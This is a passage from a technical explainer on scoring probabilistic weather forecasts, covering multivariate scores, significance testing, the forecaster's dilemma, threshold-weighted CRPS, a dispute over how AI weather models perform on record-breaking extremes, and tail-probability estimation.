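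This check doesn't test the forecast's shape, so the two-peak forecast and the matching Gaussian both pass. A forecaster can also pass with a spread that is wrong every day. If the true standard deviation alternates between 1 °C and 7 °C, a forecaster who always issues a standard deviation of 5 °C passes, since $(1^2+7^2)/2 = 5^2$.

The rank histogram is a useful second check on ensemble spread. *FourCastNet 3* (Bonev, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) reports both checks for a 50-member AI weather ensemble. Both show that the spread is slightly too large during the first day and then too small, before the histogram gradually flattens. Neither check establishes whether the probabilities of rare extremes are reliable, which requires separate tests of tail calibration.

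### Scoring several places together

A forecast can be calibrated at every location and still give the wrong probabilities for combinations of outcomes across locations. In the example of a storm that will drop 40 mm of rain on either town A or town B, suppose one forecaster gives those two outcomes equal probability and another gives each town an independent 50% chance of 40 mm. When the storm hits A, both forecasters have a CRPS of 10 mm in each town.

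The energy score extends the CRPS to a list of quantities by replacing absolute differences with straight-line distances:

$$\text{ES}(F,\mathbf y) = \mathbb{E}\lVert\mathbf X-\mathbf y\rVert - \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\lVert\mathbf X-\mathbf X'\rVert$$

Here $\mathbf y$ lists the outcomes, and $\mathbf X$ and $\mathbf X'$ are independent draws from the joint forecast. The energy score has ordinary and fair estimators like those for the CRPS; *STIPP* (2026), a paper on forecasts for the French Alps, uses the fair one. The forecaster who expects a single storm scores 14.1 and the other 17.1, so the energy score distinguishes the two forecasts.

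It is less sensitive to errors in the dependence between quantities than to errors in their means, and it can lose power when there are many quantities. Quantities in different units also need rescaling first, or the one with the largest numbers will dominate.

The variogram score looks directly at differences between places:

$$\text{VS}(F,\mathbf y) = \sum_{i<j}w_{ij}\left(|y_i-y_j|^p - \mathbb{E}|X_i-X_j|^p\right)^2$$

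The weights $w_{ij}$ usually favour nearby pairs, and Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen report good results with $p = 0.5$. With a weight of 1, the single-storm forecaster scores 0 and the other 10, a much clearer separation. But a forecaster who was certain that the storm would hit town B also scores 0, because the difference between the towns has the right size. Adding 100 mm to the forecast for both towns in every member wouldn't change the score. The variogram score is proper but not strictly proper, so it should be used alongside the energy score or the CRPS.

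It is often simpler to score a quantity that depends on the combination, such as the total or the maximum. The single-storm forecaster is certain that the two towns' total rainfall will be 40 mm and has a CRPS of zero for it, while the other forecaster has a CRPS of 5 mm. *WeatherNext 3* does something similar by averaging or taking the maximum over patches of the map before computing the CRPS.

### Making the comparison

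Average scores are comparable only if every forecaster predicted the same cases. A forecaster who skipped a stormy week may look better because calm weather is easier to predict. All forecasts should also be scored against the same verifying data, because the choice of data can affect rankings, particularly for extremes.

A skill score compares a forecast with a reference. It is 1 minus the ratio of the forecast's average score to the reference's. The usual reference is climatology, the distribution of past outcomes for that place and time of year. When the two-peak temperature pattern shifts from day to day with a standard deviation of 5 °C, climatology has an expected CRPS of 3.23 °C. The true distribution then has a skill of 0.54, the matching Gaussian 0.51, and the mean issued as a single number 0.29. A perfect five-member ensemble scored with the ordinary estimator gets only 0.45. Small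 samples also degrade the reference, and Ferro, Richardson and Weigel (2008) recommend a reference that accounts for ensemble size.

One of ECMWF's headline measures is the lead time at which the CRPS skill for temperature at an altitude of about 1.5 km falls below 25%. According to ECMWF's *Evaluation of ensemble forecasts*, forecasts for 9 to 10 days ahead have become as good as those for 4 to 5 days ahead were in the late 1990s.

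The reference forecast has to distinguish between places and seasons. If one island is always warmer than another, using a single climatology for both gives forecasters credit for knowing which island is warmer. Skill scores can also be improper even when the underlying score is proper, so it is safer to choose the best forecast by average score and use the skill score to present the result.

To test whether a difference is more than luck, the evaluator works with the paired differences in score. Let $\bar d$ be the average of the $n$ differences. The Diebold–Mariano test divides it by its standard error:

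$$t = \frac{\sqrt n\,\bar d}{\hat\sigma}, \qquad \hat\sigma^2 = \hat\gamma_0 + 2\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}\hat\gamma_j$$

Here $\hat\gamma_0$ is the variance of the differences, $\hat\gamma_j$ is their covariance at a lag of $j$ steps, and $k$ is the forecast lead time in steps. If the forecasters are equally good, $|t|$ exceeds 2 in about 5% of large samples.

The covariances matter because consecutive forecasts often share the same weather. For 400 daily forecasts made three days ahead, with an average difference of 0.05 °C and a standard deviation of 0.5 °C, treating the days as independent gives $t = 2.0$. If the differences have correlations of 2/3 and 1/3 at lags of one and two days, the variance $\hat\sigma^2$ triples and $t$ falls to 1.2, which is weak evidence.

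A block bootstrap accounts for dependence without this formula. The evaluator draws whole blocks of consecutive cases at random, with replacement, recalculates the average difference, and repeats the process hundreds of times to get a confidence interval. Roberts resampled calendar months this way. Neighbouring grid points aren't independent either, so an evaluator with maps should average the differences over each map before resampling the dates.

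Even 1,000 cases may be too few to rank similar forecasts. In Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen's simulation, a lognormal forecast had a better CRPS than the fitted Gaussian over 1,000 Gaussian outcomes, and the Gaussian came out ahead only with a much larger sample. They also cite Geer's finding that detecting a 0.5% improvement takes at least 400 global forecasts.

Large tests can instead make very small differences statistically significant. Delefosse and colleagues compared two ways of adding detail to AI forecasts over 732 start dates, and some differences were significant but typically only about 0.001 in the score. An evaluator who tests twenty combinations of variable and lead time should also expect about one to be significant at the 5% level by chance. The report should therefore give the size and confidence interval of every difference, including those that were not significant.

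## Scoring forecasts of extremes

After a disaster, people tend to ask how good the forecast was. An earthquake at L'Aquila in Italy killed 309 people in 2009, and in 2012 a court sentenced six scientists and a government official to six years in prison over the lack of a warning. (The Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015.) Economists who had predicted the financial crisis of 2007–08 became famous afterwards. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) uses such cases to introduce the problem that, if forecasts are judged only on extreme outcomes, a forecaster does well by always predicting one.

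### A forecaster who is always 2.5 too high

Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 cases. For each case, they drew a mean $\mu$ from a Gaussian with mean zero and variance 1/3, then drew the outcome from a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and variance 2/3. The "perfect" forecaster knows $\mu$ and issues $N(\mu, 2/3)$. The "unconditional" forecaster knows only the overall distribution and issues $N(0,1)$ every time. The "extremist" knows $\mu$ but adds 2.5 to it. They scored all three forecasters on every case, and then again on only the cases where the outcome was above 1.64, which are the largest 5%.

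| Forecaster | Squared error, all cases | Squared error, largest 5% | CRPS, all cases | CRPS, largest 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 | 0.46 | 0.96 |
| Unconditional | 0.99 | 4.30 | 0.57 | 1.48 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 | 2.05 | 0.79 |

Over all cases, the extremist's mean squared error is ten times the perfect forecaster's, but on the largest outcomes it is much lower. The ranking also reverses under the CRPS and the logarithmic score, so issuing a full distribution and using a proper score doesn't solve the problem if the evaluator discards the ordinary cases.

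### Why selecting by outcome rewards exaggeration

A very large outcome usually takes both a high mean and good luck, and the perfect forecaster knows only the mean. In this simulation, when the outcome is $y$, the perfect forecast averages $y/3$. The largest 5% of outcomes average about 2.1. For an outcome of that size, the perfect forecast is typically 0.7, which is 1.4 too low, while the extremist's is 3.2, only 1.1 too high. Yet the perfect forecast has no bias that a user could correct, because when it is 0.7, the outcomes average 0.7.

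Luck matters less when the outcome is more predictable. In this example, the extremist has a lower squared error on the largest 5% of outcomes only if the unpredictable part makes up more than about 61% of the variance (in the simulation it is 67%). The dilemma is therefore worst for outcomes that are hard to predict, such as earthquakes and economic growth, and much milder for tomorrow's temperature.

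There is also a general result. Suppose an evaluator multiplies a proper score by a weight $w(y)$ that depends on the outcome, and a forecaster believes the density $g$. The forecaster's expected penalty is then lowest for the report

$$f(y) = \frac{w(y)\,g(y)}{\int w(z)\,g(z)\,dz}$$

If each score is multiplied by a weight that is 1 when the outcome is above a threshold and 0 when it is below, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting their own distribution with everything below the threshold removed. Someone who believes there is a 5% chance of a flood does best by reporting 100%, because the forecast only counts if there is a flood. Deleting the ordinary cases ranks forecasts the same way as giving those cases zero weight.

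The mistake is easy to make outside weather forecasting too. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (Tichy, 2023) describes a retailer that checks its sales forecasts by looking up the best-selling and worst-selling items of the day. Even if every forecast is the true expected number of sales, the best sellers will usually look under-forecast. The items that sold nothing will all look over-forecast, because expected sales are always above zero. Tichy recommends grouping items by their forecast instead, for example by checking whether all the items forecast to sell about ten sold ten on average.

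### Scores that still count the false alarms

The simplest remedy is to choose a threshold before seeing the outcomes and compute the Brier score for forecasts of exceeding it, over every case. A forecaster who always gives a high probability then scores poorly on all the days when the threshold isn't exceeded.

The Brier score at a single threshold ignores how far above it the outcome was. The threshold-weighted CRPS covers a whole range of thresholds by putting a weight inside the CRPS integral. Splitting the integral at the outcome $y$ gives

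$$\text{twCRPS}(F,y) = \int_{-\infty}^{y} w(z)\,F(z)^2\,dz + \int_{y}^{\infty} w(z)\,(1-F(z))^2\,dz$$

The score stays proper because the weight here depends on the threshold $z$, not on the outcome $y$. The usual choice is $w(z) = 1$ above some value $t$ and 0 below it, so the score adds up the Brier scores for all thresholds above $t$. *Evaluating extreme precipitation forecasts* (Loveday and Hertneky, 2025) gives the example of users who only make decisions above 40 °C, for whom $t$ would be 40. A weight that rises smoothly around $t$ also works.

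With this choice of weight there is an easier way to compute the score. Replace every forecast value below $t$ with $t$, do the same to the outcome, and compute the ordinary CRPS. With $v(x) = \max(x,t)$,

$$\text{twCRPS}(F,y) = \mathbb{E}|v(X)-v(y)| - \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}|v(X)-v(X')|$$

For example, with a threshold of 8 mm, the five rainfall members from earlier (1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 mm) become 8, 8, 8, 8 and 10 mm after clipping. If 5 mm falls, the outcome is also clipped to 8 mm, and the ordinary estimator gives a score of 0.08 mm. If 12 mm falls, it gives 3.28 mm.

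Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, illustrate the score with a temperature forecast of $N(41,1)$ in °C and a threshold of 40 °C. Clipping moves the 16% of the probability that lies below 40 °C to exactly 40 °C. If the outcome is 43 °C, the score is

$$\int_{40}^{43}F(z)^2dz + \int_{43}^{\infty}(1-F(z))^2dz \approx 1.45$$

If the outcome is 40 °C or anything lower, it is

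$$\int_{40}^{\infty}(1-F(z))^2dz \approx 0.60$$

Whether the day reaches 39 °C or only 25 °C makes no difference, but the false alarm still costs 0.60.

A cooler forecast of $N(39,1)$ scores 2.84 at 43 °C and less than 0.01 on a day below the 40 °C threshold. An evaluator who looked only at the hot days would always prefer the warmer forecast. If a 43 °C day and a day below 40 °C were the only two possibilities, the warmer forecast would have the better average threshold-weighted CRPS only when the hot day happened more than about 30% of the time.

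The threshold-weighted CRPS ignores everything below the threshold, so two forecasts can get the same score and still differ greatly for ordinary weather. For this reason, the unweighted CRPS should be reported alongside it. Raising the threshold never raises the score and usually lowers it, for good and bad forecasts alike, so forecasts should be compared only at the same threshold.

### Inflation forecasts, ranked three ways

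Lerch and colleagues tried this on real forecasts of US inflation and GDP growth for every quarter from early 1985 to mid-2011. They compared four statistical models, two that predict each series from its own past and two that also use the other series, as well as unemployment and interest rates. One model of each type has constant volatility, and in the other the volatility and other parameters drift over time. The table shows scores for forecasts of inflation in the current quarter. "High" means inflation above 0.98% in the quarter, which happened in roughly a tenth of the 106 quarters.

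| Model | CRPS, all quarters | CRPS, high-inflation quarters only | Threshold-weighted CRPS, all quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own past, constant | 0.167 | 0.214 | 0.026 |
| Own past, drifting | 0.143 | 0.236 | 0.018 |
| Several series, constant | 0.170 | 0.203 | 0.027 |
| Several series, drifting | 0.162 | 0.302 | 0.022 |

The two proper scores rank the models in the same order. The middle column ranks the worst model first and the best one third. For GDP growth, restricting the evaluation to the weakest quarters also moved a constant-volatility model to the top. The selected quarters also gave an absurd result, in which all four models seemed better at forecasting inflation four quarters ahead than in the current quarter.

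### What weighting does to statistical power

In the inflation and GDP study, focusing the score on the tail generally didn't make differences there easier to detect. Diebold–Mariano tests mostly gave larger p-values with the threshold-weighted CRPS than with the ordinary CRPS, so the evidence for the better model was weaker.

The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic theorem about statistical tests, partly explains this. If one of two forecast distributions is exactly right, the most powerful test of which one it is uses the ratio of their densities at every outcome. The logarithm of that ratio is the difference between their ordinary logarithmic scores, so discarding information from the middle of the distribution can't make the test more powerful. In a simulation with Gaussian outcomes and a heavier-tailed rival forecast, Lerch and colleagues found that the unweighted logarithmic score had much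 more power than the weighted scores when the threshold was extreme.

They then designed an experiment to favour the weighted scores. The competing forecasts differed only above zero, neither was exactly right, and each test used 100 outcomes. When the true distribution was Gaussian, raising the threshold helped the threshold-weighted CRPS pick the better forecast. When the true distribution had a heavy tail, raising the threshold made it pick the better forecast less and less often, and the worse one more often.

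This happens because very few outcomes exceed a high threshold. If each outcome has a 0.1% chance of exceeding it, a sample of 100 cases contains no exceedances about 90% of the time. The score then depends only on how much probability each forecaster put above the threshold, and less is better, so a forecaster who correctly warned of a heavy tail loses to one who ruled it out. The apparent success with Gaussian outcomes may have had the same cause, since the better forecast there also had the lighter tail.

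Weighting can still be worthwhile because it measures performance at the extremes, where an unweighted score can miss differences. Loveday and Hertneky cite a comparison of temperature forecasts by meteorologists with automated guidance. Ordinary mean squared error showed no significant difference between them, but a threshold-weighted version showed that the meteorologists were better at extremes. If users care about the extremes, the evaluator should use a weighted score and collect enough events. A few years of data are not enough for a threshold that outcomes cross once a decade.

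### The case against AI models on record-breaking weather

These points were central to a 2026 dispute about AI weather models. It began with *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, by Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026). They worried that AI models, which learn from a few decades of past weather, might fail when the weather goes beyond it. They used ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather from observations and a model, to find the highest and lowest temperature and the highest wind speed for each grid cell and calendar month in 1979–2017. They collected every case in 2020 that broke one of these records: 162,751 for heat, 32,991 for cold and 53,345 for wind.

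Across all cases, the AI models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi mostly had lower RMSE than HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. In record-breaking cases, HRES had lower RMSE at nearly every lead time, with the largest gap at short lead times. The AI models also forecast too few records. For heat records, they underpredicted the temperature by an amount that grew almost linearly with the margin over the old record. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models behave as if they had an "implicit (soft) cap" and have a structural problem with extrapolation.

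To address the forecaster's dilemma, they ran a second test on cases chosen because the forecast, rather than the outcome, exceeded the record. HRES did better again. It also did better in 2018, and when they evaluated HRES and operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather against the same ECMWF analysis. The finding is therefore solid as a description of the forecast values. Someone who waits for a single AI forecast to exceed the record before issuing a warning will miss more records than someone who does the same with HRES.

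The explanation is less certain. These AI models learned to minimise squared error, so their forecasts approximate the mean of the possible outcomes, while HRES is one realistic run. Suppose a perfect probabilistic forecast for a day is Gaussian with mean 38 °C and standard deviation 2 °C, the old record is 40 °C, and the forecaster issues only the mean. An evaluator who looks only at such days when the temperature broke the record will find that every forecast was more than 2 °C too low.

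| Days selected | Average temperature on those days | Error of the 38 °C forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Above 40 °C | 41.1 °C | −3.1 °C |
| Above 42 °C | 42.7 °C | −4.7 °C |
| Above 44 °C | 44.6 °C | −6.6 °C |

The underprediction grows almost linearly with the margin, although this forecaster has no cap of any kind. Van Velthoven and colleagues prove the general version. For a given forecast situation, the error of a perfect mean becomes more negative, or at least no less negative, each time the evaluator raises the cutoff. (Real curves pool many situations, so they needn't follow this pattern exactly.)

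A comparison within ECMWF's own system supports the same point without involving AI models. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, found that for heat records in 2022, HRES predicted higher temperatures than the mean of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble in more than 80% of cases, and therefore had a much lower RMSE. HRES's finer grid may account for part of the gap, but the gap does not show that ECMWF's ensemble is unable to extrapolate.

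Averaging probably doesn't fully explain the gap that Zhang and colleagues found. The gap was largest at short lead times, when there is little uncertainty to average over and the mean should be close to a single run.

### The same forecasts after recalibration

Biegert and colleagues instead examined whether higher values in this kind of forecast go with a higher chance of an extreme. They used isotonic regression, as for the potential CRPS, to turn the single forecasts of GraphCast, Pangu-Weather, FuXi and HRES into distributions, and scored these with the threshold-weighted CRPS.

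For 2020, with ERA5 as the reference for every model, the AI models mostly scored better. GraphCast beat HRES on monthly records for every variable, type of record and lead time. The ranking of the models hardly changed as the threshold rose from ordinary values to records. If the AI models failed specifically at extremes, they should have ranked lower at the higher thresholds.

This design measures information that a forecaster could extract, which is hardest to do for records. The isotonic method assigns probability only to values in the data it was fitted to. If those data come from the archive that defines the records, every fitted distribution gives a new record zero probability. On new data, all models get the same score, however good they are. The result is therefore evidence that GraphCast's forecasts contain useful information about records, but a weather service would still need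 another method to turn them into probabilities.

Biegert and colleagues also describe a follow-up that three of them wrote with Zhang. It covers records in 2022 and gives all the models, including Microsoft's Aurora, the same starting data and the same reference. Scoring only the observed records favoured HRES, as before. With the recalibrated distributions, HRES was best at short lead times but no longer consistently ahead. With a threshold-weighted squared error, it was worst at long lead times. The AI models' errors came mainly from missed records, and those of HRES from false alarms. The follow-up attributes the changes in ranking mostly to miscalibration, which recalibration can correct, and less to differences in how well the models distinguish extreme days from ordinary ones. HRES's lead at short lead times gives some support to Zhang and colleagues, because it remained after recalibration.

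Rain is harder than temperature, and the evidence on it is thinner. Loveday and Hertneky compared GraphCast with HRRR, a US physics-based model with a 3 km grid, at weather stations over 32 months. They treated the forecasts at neighbouring grid points as an ensemble. When the neighbourhoods were of similar size, HRRR was better at extreme rainfall only at short lead times. The test covered only the first 48 hours of each forecast and compared the models as issued, so it can't separate the effect of HRRR's physics from that of its much finer grid.

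### Four AI ensembles against ECMWF's

Zhang and colleagues expected AI ensembles to have similar trouble with records because they learn from the same data. In October 2026 Van Velthoven and colleagues tested this without recalibration. They compared the scores of ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast, WeatherNext 2 (the operational version of Google DeepMind's FGN) and GenCast-mini (a reduced version of GenCast) with those of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. The forecasts covered temperature and wind over land in 2022, two to ten days ahead, on a 1.5-degree grid.

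The thresholds started at the ERA5 records for each grid cell and calendar month in 1979–2021. For heat, the team raised them in steps measured in standard deviations of the local monthly maximum; for cold, they lowered them using the monthly minimum. The scores included every case at every threshold, whether or not it broke the record, and fair estimators corrected for the different ensemble sizes. The percentages below are reductions in the threshold-weighted CRPS relative to ECMWF's ensemble, from the least to the most successful AI model.

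| | Heat | Cold |
|---|---|---|
| At the record, 2 days ahead | 18 to 34% | 34 to 41% |
| At the record, 10 days ahead | 2 to 10% | 9 to 17% |
| Two standard deviations beyond the record, 2 days ahead | 55 to 62% | 20 to 42% |
| Cases beyond the record | 5,129 | 1,665 |
| Cases two standard deviations beyond | 28 | 203 |

The results for wind were mixed. Two days ahead, with the threshold at the record, three of the AI models scored 16 to 19% better than ECMWF's ensemble, while GenCast-mini scored 29% worse. Ten days ahead, with the threshold two standard deviations beyond the record, U-Cast and WeatherNext 2 were both about 5% worse. Only ArchesWeatherGen stayed ahead of ECMWF's ensemble throughout. But two days ahead, its CRPS for wind over all cases was almost 20% worse than the ensemble's, so a good score for records doesn't guarantee a good score for ordinary days.

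AI's large apparent advantage at the most extreme heat threshold is based on only 28 cases. Each case is one grid cell at one time, and neighbouring cells often belong to the same heatwave, so the number of separate events may be much smaller. With so few events, the score depends mainly on false alarms, as in the heavy-tail simulation.

The occurrence ratio is the average forecast probability of an event divided by how often the event happened, so a ratio of 1 means that the forecasts predicted the event as often as it happened, on average. In two-day forecasts of heat two standard deviations beyond the record, the ratio was 8.3 for ECMWF's ensemble, 2.5 for GenCast-mini, 2.2 for U-Cast, 0.68 for WeatherNext 2 and 0.64 for ArchesWeatherGen. ECMWF's ensemble predicted such heat about eight times as often as it happened, and much of the AI models' growing advantage came from avoiding that.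 Some of the excess may not be a forecasting error, because the thresholds come from ERA5 and ECMWF's current model has a slightly different climate. The model can therefore exceed an ERA5 record in weather that isn't exceptional in its own climate.

Van Velthoven and colleagues also computed the ordinary CRPS on the record-breaking cases alone. For forecasts two days ahead, with the threshold at the heat record, WeatherNext 2's threshold-weighted CRPS, a proper score, was 21% better than that of ECMWF's ensemble, but its ordinary CRPS on the record days was 3% worse. With the threshold two standard deviations beyond the record, its threshold-weighted CRPS was 61% better and its ordinary CRPS on the selected days was 18% worse. The team calculated that about 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement at the record came from days without a record, compared with 54 to 58% for the other three AI models.

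Scoring only the selected days favours any ensemble that predicts extreme heat too often, as ECMWF's did, so those scores shouldn't be treated as the real test. But the split does change how to interpret the 21%. WeatherNext 2 was better at avoiding false alarms, which is valuable to anyone who pays for each unnecessary warning, but it was no better at predicting the heat that occurred. For cold, the gain came from better forecasts of the events themselves. Two standard deviations beyond the cold record, WeatherNext 2's average score on the days that broke the threshold was 0.38 °C, against 0.74 °C for ECMWF's ensemble.

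### When the reference decides the winner

All these scores need a reference to treat as the truth. ERA5 uses one older version of ECMWF's model for the whole period and has a grid spacing of about 31 km. In 2022, ECMWF's operational analysis, its estimate of the atmosphere at the start of a forecast, used a newer model and had a grid spacing of about 9 km. Often, a record is broken in one dataset but not in the other.

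Van Velthoven and colleagues returned to single forecasts for 2020 and scored them against each reference on the same ERA5 heat records. These are the RMSEs in °C for forecasts two days ahead.

| Model | Against ERA5 | Against the operational analysis |
|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.27 | 0.87 |
| GraphCast | 1.42 | 1.40 |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48 | 1.42 |
| FuXi | 1.42 | 1.49 |

HRES is the worst model in one column and the best in the other. The main comparison by Zhang and colleagues judged the AI models against ERA5 and HRES against the operational analysis. Each model had the reference that suited it, but the comparison was then between errors on different events, measured against different truths. The reversal also appeared in cases where an AI model and HRES had both forecast a heat record, so selection by outcome didn't cause it. For wind, HRES had the lowest error on observed records whichever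 reference the team used, and the original finding has held up better for wind than for temperature.

The ensembles' scores also depend on the reference data. Against the operational analysis, the three AI ensembles trained only on ERA5 were generally worse than ECMWF's at the heat-record threshold, though mostly better at more extreme thresholds. WeatherNext 2, which had been fine-tuned on the operational analysis, kept a large advantage in overall temperature CRPS for forecasts two days ahead. An AI model reproduces the climate of its training data, which improves its score when it is verified against those data.

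Wessel and colleagues tested two AI ensembles on heat in 2022, using a much finer grid, and also found that the result depended on which dataset the forecasts were verified against. ERA5 had 622,799 record-breaking cases and the operational analysis had 795,818, but only 317,268 were in both. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score for records by 24% and WeatherGen, the operational GenCast, improved it by 21% when verified against the operational analysis. When verified against ERA5, ECMWF's ensemble had the better score at that lead time.

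Thermometer readings from 5,778 weather stations served as a tiebreaker between the two reference datasets. Against these readings, WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score for records by 10% at 72 hours and 19% at 84 hours, and WeatherGen improved it by 7% and 16%. Both reference datasets use these observations as input, so the check isn't fully independent, but the readings are the closest of the three to the temperatures people experienced. The results make the advantage for heat more credible, but at 72 hours the gains are less than half as large as those against the operational analysis.

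The same study shows how a score that ignores false alarms can mislead. Between 39 and 45% of the heat records were above every member of ECMWF's ensemble, compared with 9 to 17% for WeatherNext 2. A simple statistical correction lowered ECMWF's figure to 9 to 16%, but partly because the corrected ensemble forecast records too often, about 1.4 times as often as they happened. Its Brier score was only 14% better than the uncorrected ensemble's, compared with 24% for WeatherNext 2.

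The uncorrected ensemble predicted only about two-thirds of the records that occurred. Van Velthoven and colleagues found the opposite, an eightfold excess, at two standard deviations beyond the record. The two results use different grids, references and thresholds, and an occurrence ratio means little unless the evaluator states all three. Even a ratio of 1 doesn't show that the forecast probabilities were right, because too much probability on some days can cancel too little on others.

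None of these studies tests extrapolation separately, although that question started the dispute. A temperature that breaks the record in London may be ordinary in Madrid, and so already be in the training data of a global model. Wessel and colleagues point to a more direct experiment, in which researchers remove the extreme events from the training data, retrain the model and test whether it can still predict them. The ensemble results for records also come from a single year. Physics World reports that the team behind the original finding is now evaluating probabilistic AI models as well.

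## Checking the reliability of tail probabilities

A typical ensemble contains little direct information about rare events. Suppose an event has a probability of 1%, and a forecaster draws 50 members from the true distribution and estimates the probability as the share of members that contain the event. The chance that no member contains it is $0.99^{50} \approx 0.605$, so the estimate is zero about 60% of the time. Otherwise it is 2% or more, so it can never be the correct 1%.

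Over many days these errors average out, but that doesn't help someone who has to act each day. If protection costs 0.5% of the loss it prevents, the best policy is to protect every day. A user who acts only when at least one member forecasts the event is unprotected on 60% of days, and in the long run pays about 60% more than if they protected every day.

Estimates of tail probabilities improve slowly as the ensemble grows. For an event with a 1% probability, it takes about 300 members to have a 95% chance that at least one includes the event, and about 10,000 to estimate its probability with a standard error of a tenth of its value.

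### Extending the tail beyond the members

To estimate the probability of an event that occurs in no ensemble member, the forecaster has to assume a shape for the distribution. The simplest way is to fit a standard curve, such as a Gaussian, to all the members. But most members are near the middle, so a curve can fit them well and still be badly wrong in the tail.

Extreme value theory offers a method that uses only the values above a high threshold $t$. For most textbook distributions, the amounts by which outcomes exceed $t$ approach a generalised Pareto distribution as $t$ rises:

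$$\Pr(Y > t + x \mid Y > t) \approx \left(1 + \frac{\xi x}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

The scale $\sigma$ has the same unit as the outcome, and the shape $\xi$ determines how fast the tail falls. When $\xi = 0$, the formula becomes $e^{-x/\sigma}$. When $\xi$ is positive, the tail falls much more slowly, like a power of $x$. When $\xi$ is negative, the largest possible outcome is $t + \sigma/|\xi|$. The probability of exceeding $t + x$ is the formula's result multiplied by the probability of exceeding $t$, which the ensemble can estimate.

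For example, suppose five of 50 members have more than 20 mm of rain, and the scale is 10 mm. Three plausible shapes give these probabilities:

| Shape $\xi$ | More than 30 mm | More than 50 mm | More than 100 mm |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 3.3% | 0.10% | 0 |
| 0 | 3.7% | 0.50% | 0.003% |
| 0.2 | 4.0% | 0.95% | 0.08% |

The shapes give nearly the same probability of exceeding 30 mm, where there may still be a member or two. At 50 mm the probabilities differ by a factor of nine, and at 100 mm the probability is zero under one shape and about 1 in 1,200 under another. Five members are too few to determine which is right. With $k$ values above the threshold, the standard error of the estimated shape is roughly $(1+\xi)/\sqrt{k}$, so it is still about 0.1 with 100 values. Forecasters therefore usually estimate the shape from years of past forecasts and outcomes, and use the day's ensemble only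 to set the distribution's location and scale.

The choice of threshold is a compromise, because the formula is accurate only far out in the tail, where data are scarce. For a standard Gaussian, the limiting shape is $\xi = 0$, which gives an exponential tail. If the threshold is 1.64, which 5% of outcomes exceed, an exponential tail with the correct average excess overestimates the probability of exceeding 3.5 by a factor of about 2.5, and of exceeding 4.5 by a factor of about 16. With a threshold of 3, the probability of exceeding 3.5 is almost exactly right, and the probability of exceeding 4.5 is only twice the true value. But 10,000 outcomes contain about 500 values above 1.64 and only 13 or 14 above 3.

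Forecasters can check a tail probability by repeating the fit with several thresholds. If the estimate changes greatly, the data don't determine the probability, and the forecaster should report the range of estimates. Even a stable fit can fail if a new process starts beyond the observed values. For example, records of a river that has never overtopped its levee don't show how water levels behave once it does.

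### A wrong tail that hardly changes the score

Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, proved that no proper score is guaranteed to expose a badly extrapolated tail, even with a lot of data. Whatever the true distribution, if the forecasts under consideration include one with a heavier tail, forecasts with the wrong tail can have expected scores arbitrarily close to the best possible score. Taillardat and colleagues had already proved this for the CRPS and its weighted versions.

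The proof mixes a little of a heavy-tailed distribution into the true one. Let $G$ be the true distribution, $H$ a distribution with a heavier tail, and $F_\lambda = (1-\lambda)G + \lambda H$ the mixture that gives $H$ a small weight $\lambda$. Write $\bar S(F,G)$ for the expected score of forecast $F$ when outcomes follow $G$. If outcomes followed the mixture, a proper score would give $F_\lambda$ an expected score at least as good as that of $G$:

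$$(1-\lambda)\bar S(F_\lambda,G) + \lambda \bar S(F_\lambda,H) \le (1-\lambda)\bar S(G,G) + \lambda \bar S(G,H)$$

Propriety also means that $\bar S(F_\lambda,H)$ can't be lower than $\bar S(H,H)$. Substituting and rearranging gives

$$\bar S(F_\lambda,G) - \bar S(G,G) \le \frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}\left[\bar S(G,H) - \bar S(H,H)\right]$$

The bracket doesn't depend on $\lambda$, so the penalty for issuing $F_\lambda$ shrinks to zero as $\lambda$ does. But far enough into the tail, almost all the probability in the mixture comes from $H$, however small its weight, and the ratio of the forecast exceedance probability to the true one grows without limit as the threshold rises.

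For example, suppose the outcome follows a standard Gaussian, and the forecast gives a weight of 0.999 to that Gaussian and 0.001 to one with the same mean and a standard deviation of 10. The forecast's expected CRPS is 0.000002 above the best possible value of 0.564, and its logarithmic score is at most 0.001 worse. But the forecast gives an outcome above 5 a chance of about 1 in 3,200, when the true chance is 1 in 3.5 million. An evaluator using paired CRPS differences would need more than 100,000 independent cases before the expected gap reached two standard errors.

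Brehmer and Strokorb also show that the shape $\xi$ of a heavy tail isn't elicitable, so no score for point forecasts can guarantee that only the true shape gets the best expected score. A mixture of two heavy-tailed distributions has the larger of their two shapes, even if the component with that shape has a weight of one in a billion.

Using many proper scores at once doesn't solve the problem. Allen and colleagues considered a set of scores in which at least one always separates the truth from a heavier-tailed forecast by some minimum gap $\varepsilon$. The bracket in the inequality above is the penalty for forecasting $G$ when the truth is $H$. Applied to the mixture, the inequality makes this penalty at least $\varepsilon(1-\lambda)/\lambda$ for at least one score, and that bound grows without limit as $\lambda$ shrinks. The largest penalty in the set would therefore be infinite for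 any forecast whose tail is too light, whether it was nearly right or badly wrong, so the set couldn't rank such forecasts.

These results concern behaviour in the limit, but most users care about a particular level. A Brier score for more than 50 mm of rain, or a threshold-weighted CRPS above 50 mm, can still rank forecasts at that level if there are enough events. Brehmer and Strokorb similarly point out that practitioners usually want a high quantile or a tail average, which are easier to score than the shape of the tail.

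Counting the outcomes beyond a stated threshold can also be more informative than an average score. In 20,000 independent cases, the mixture forecast above predicts about six outcomes beyond 5, but there will almost certainly be none. If the forecast's probabilities were right, the chance of seeing none would be only 0.2%.

### Checking how often and how far

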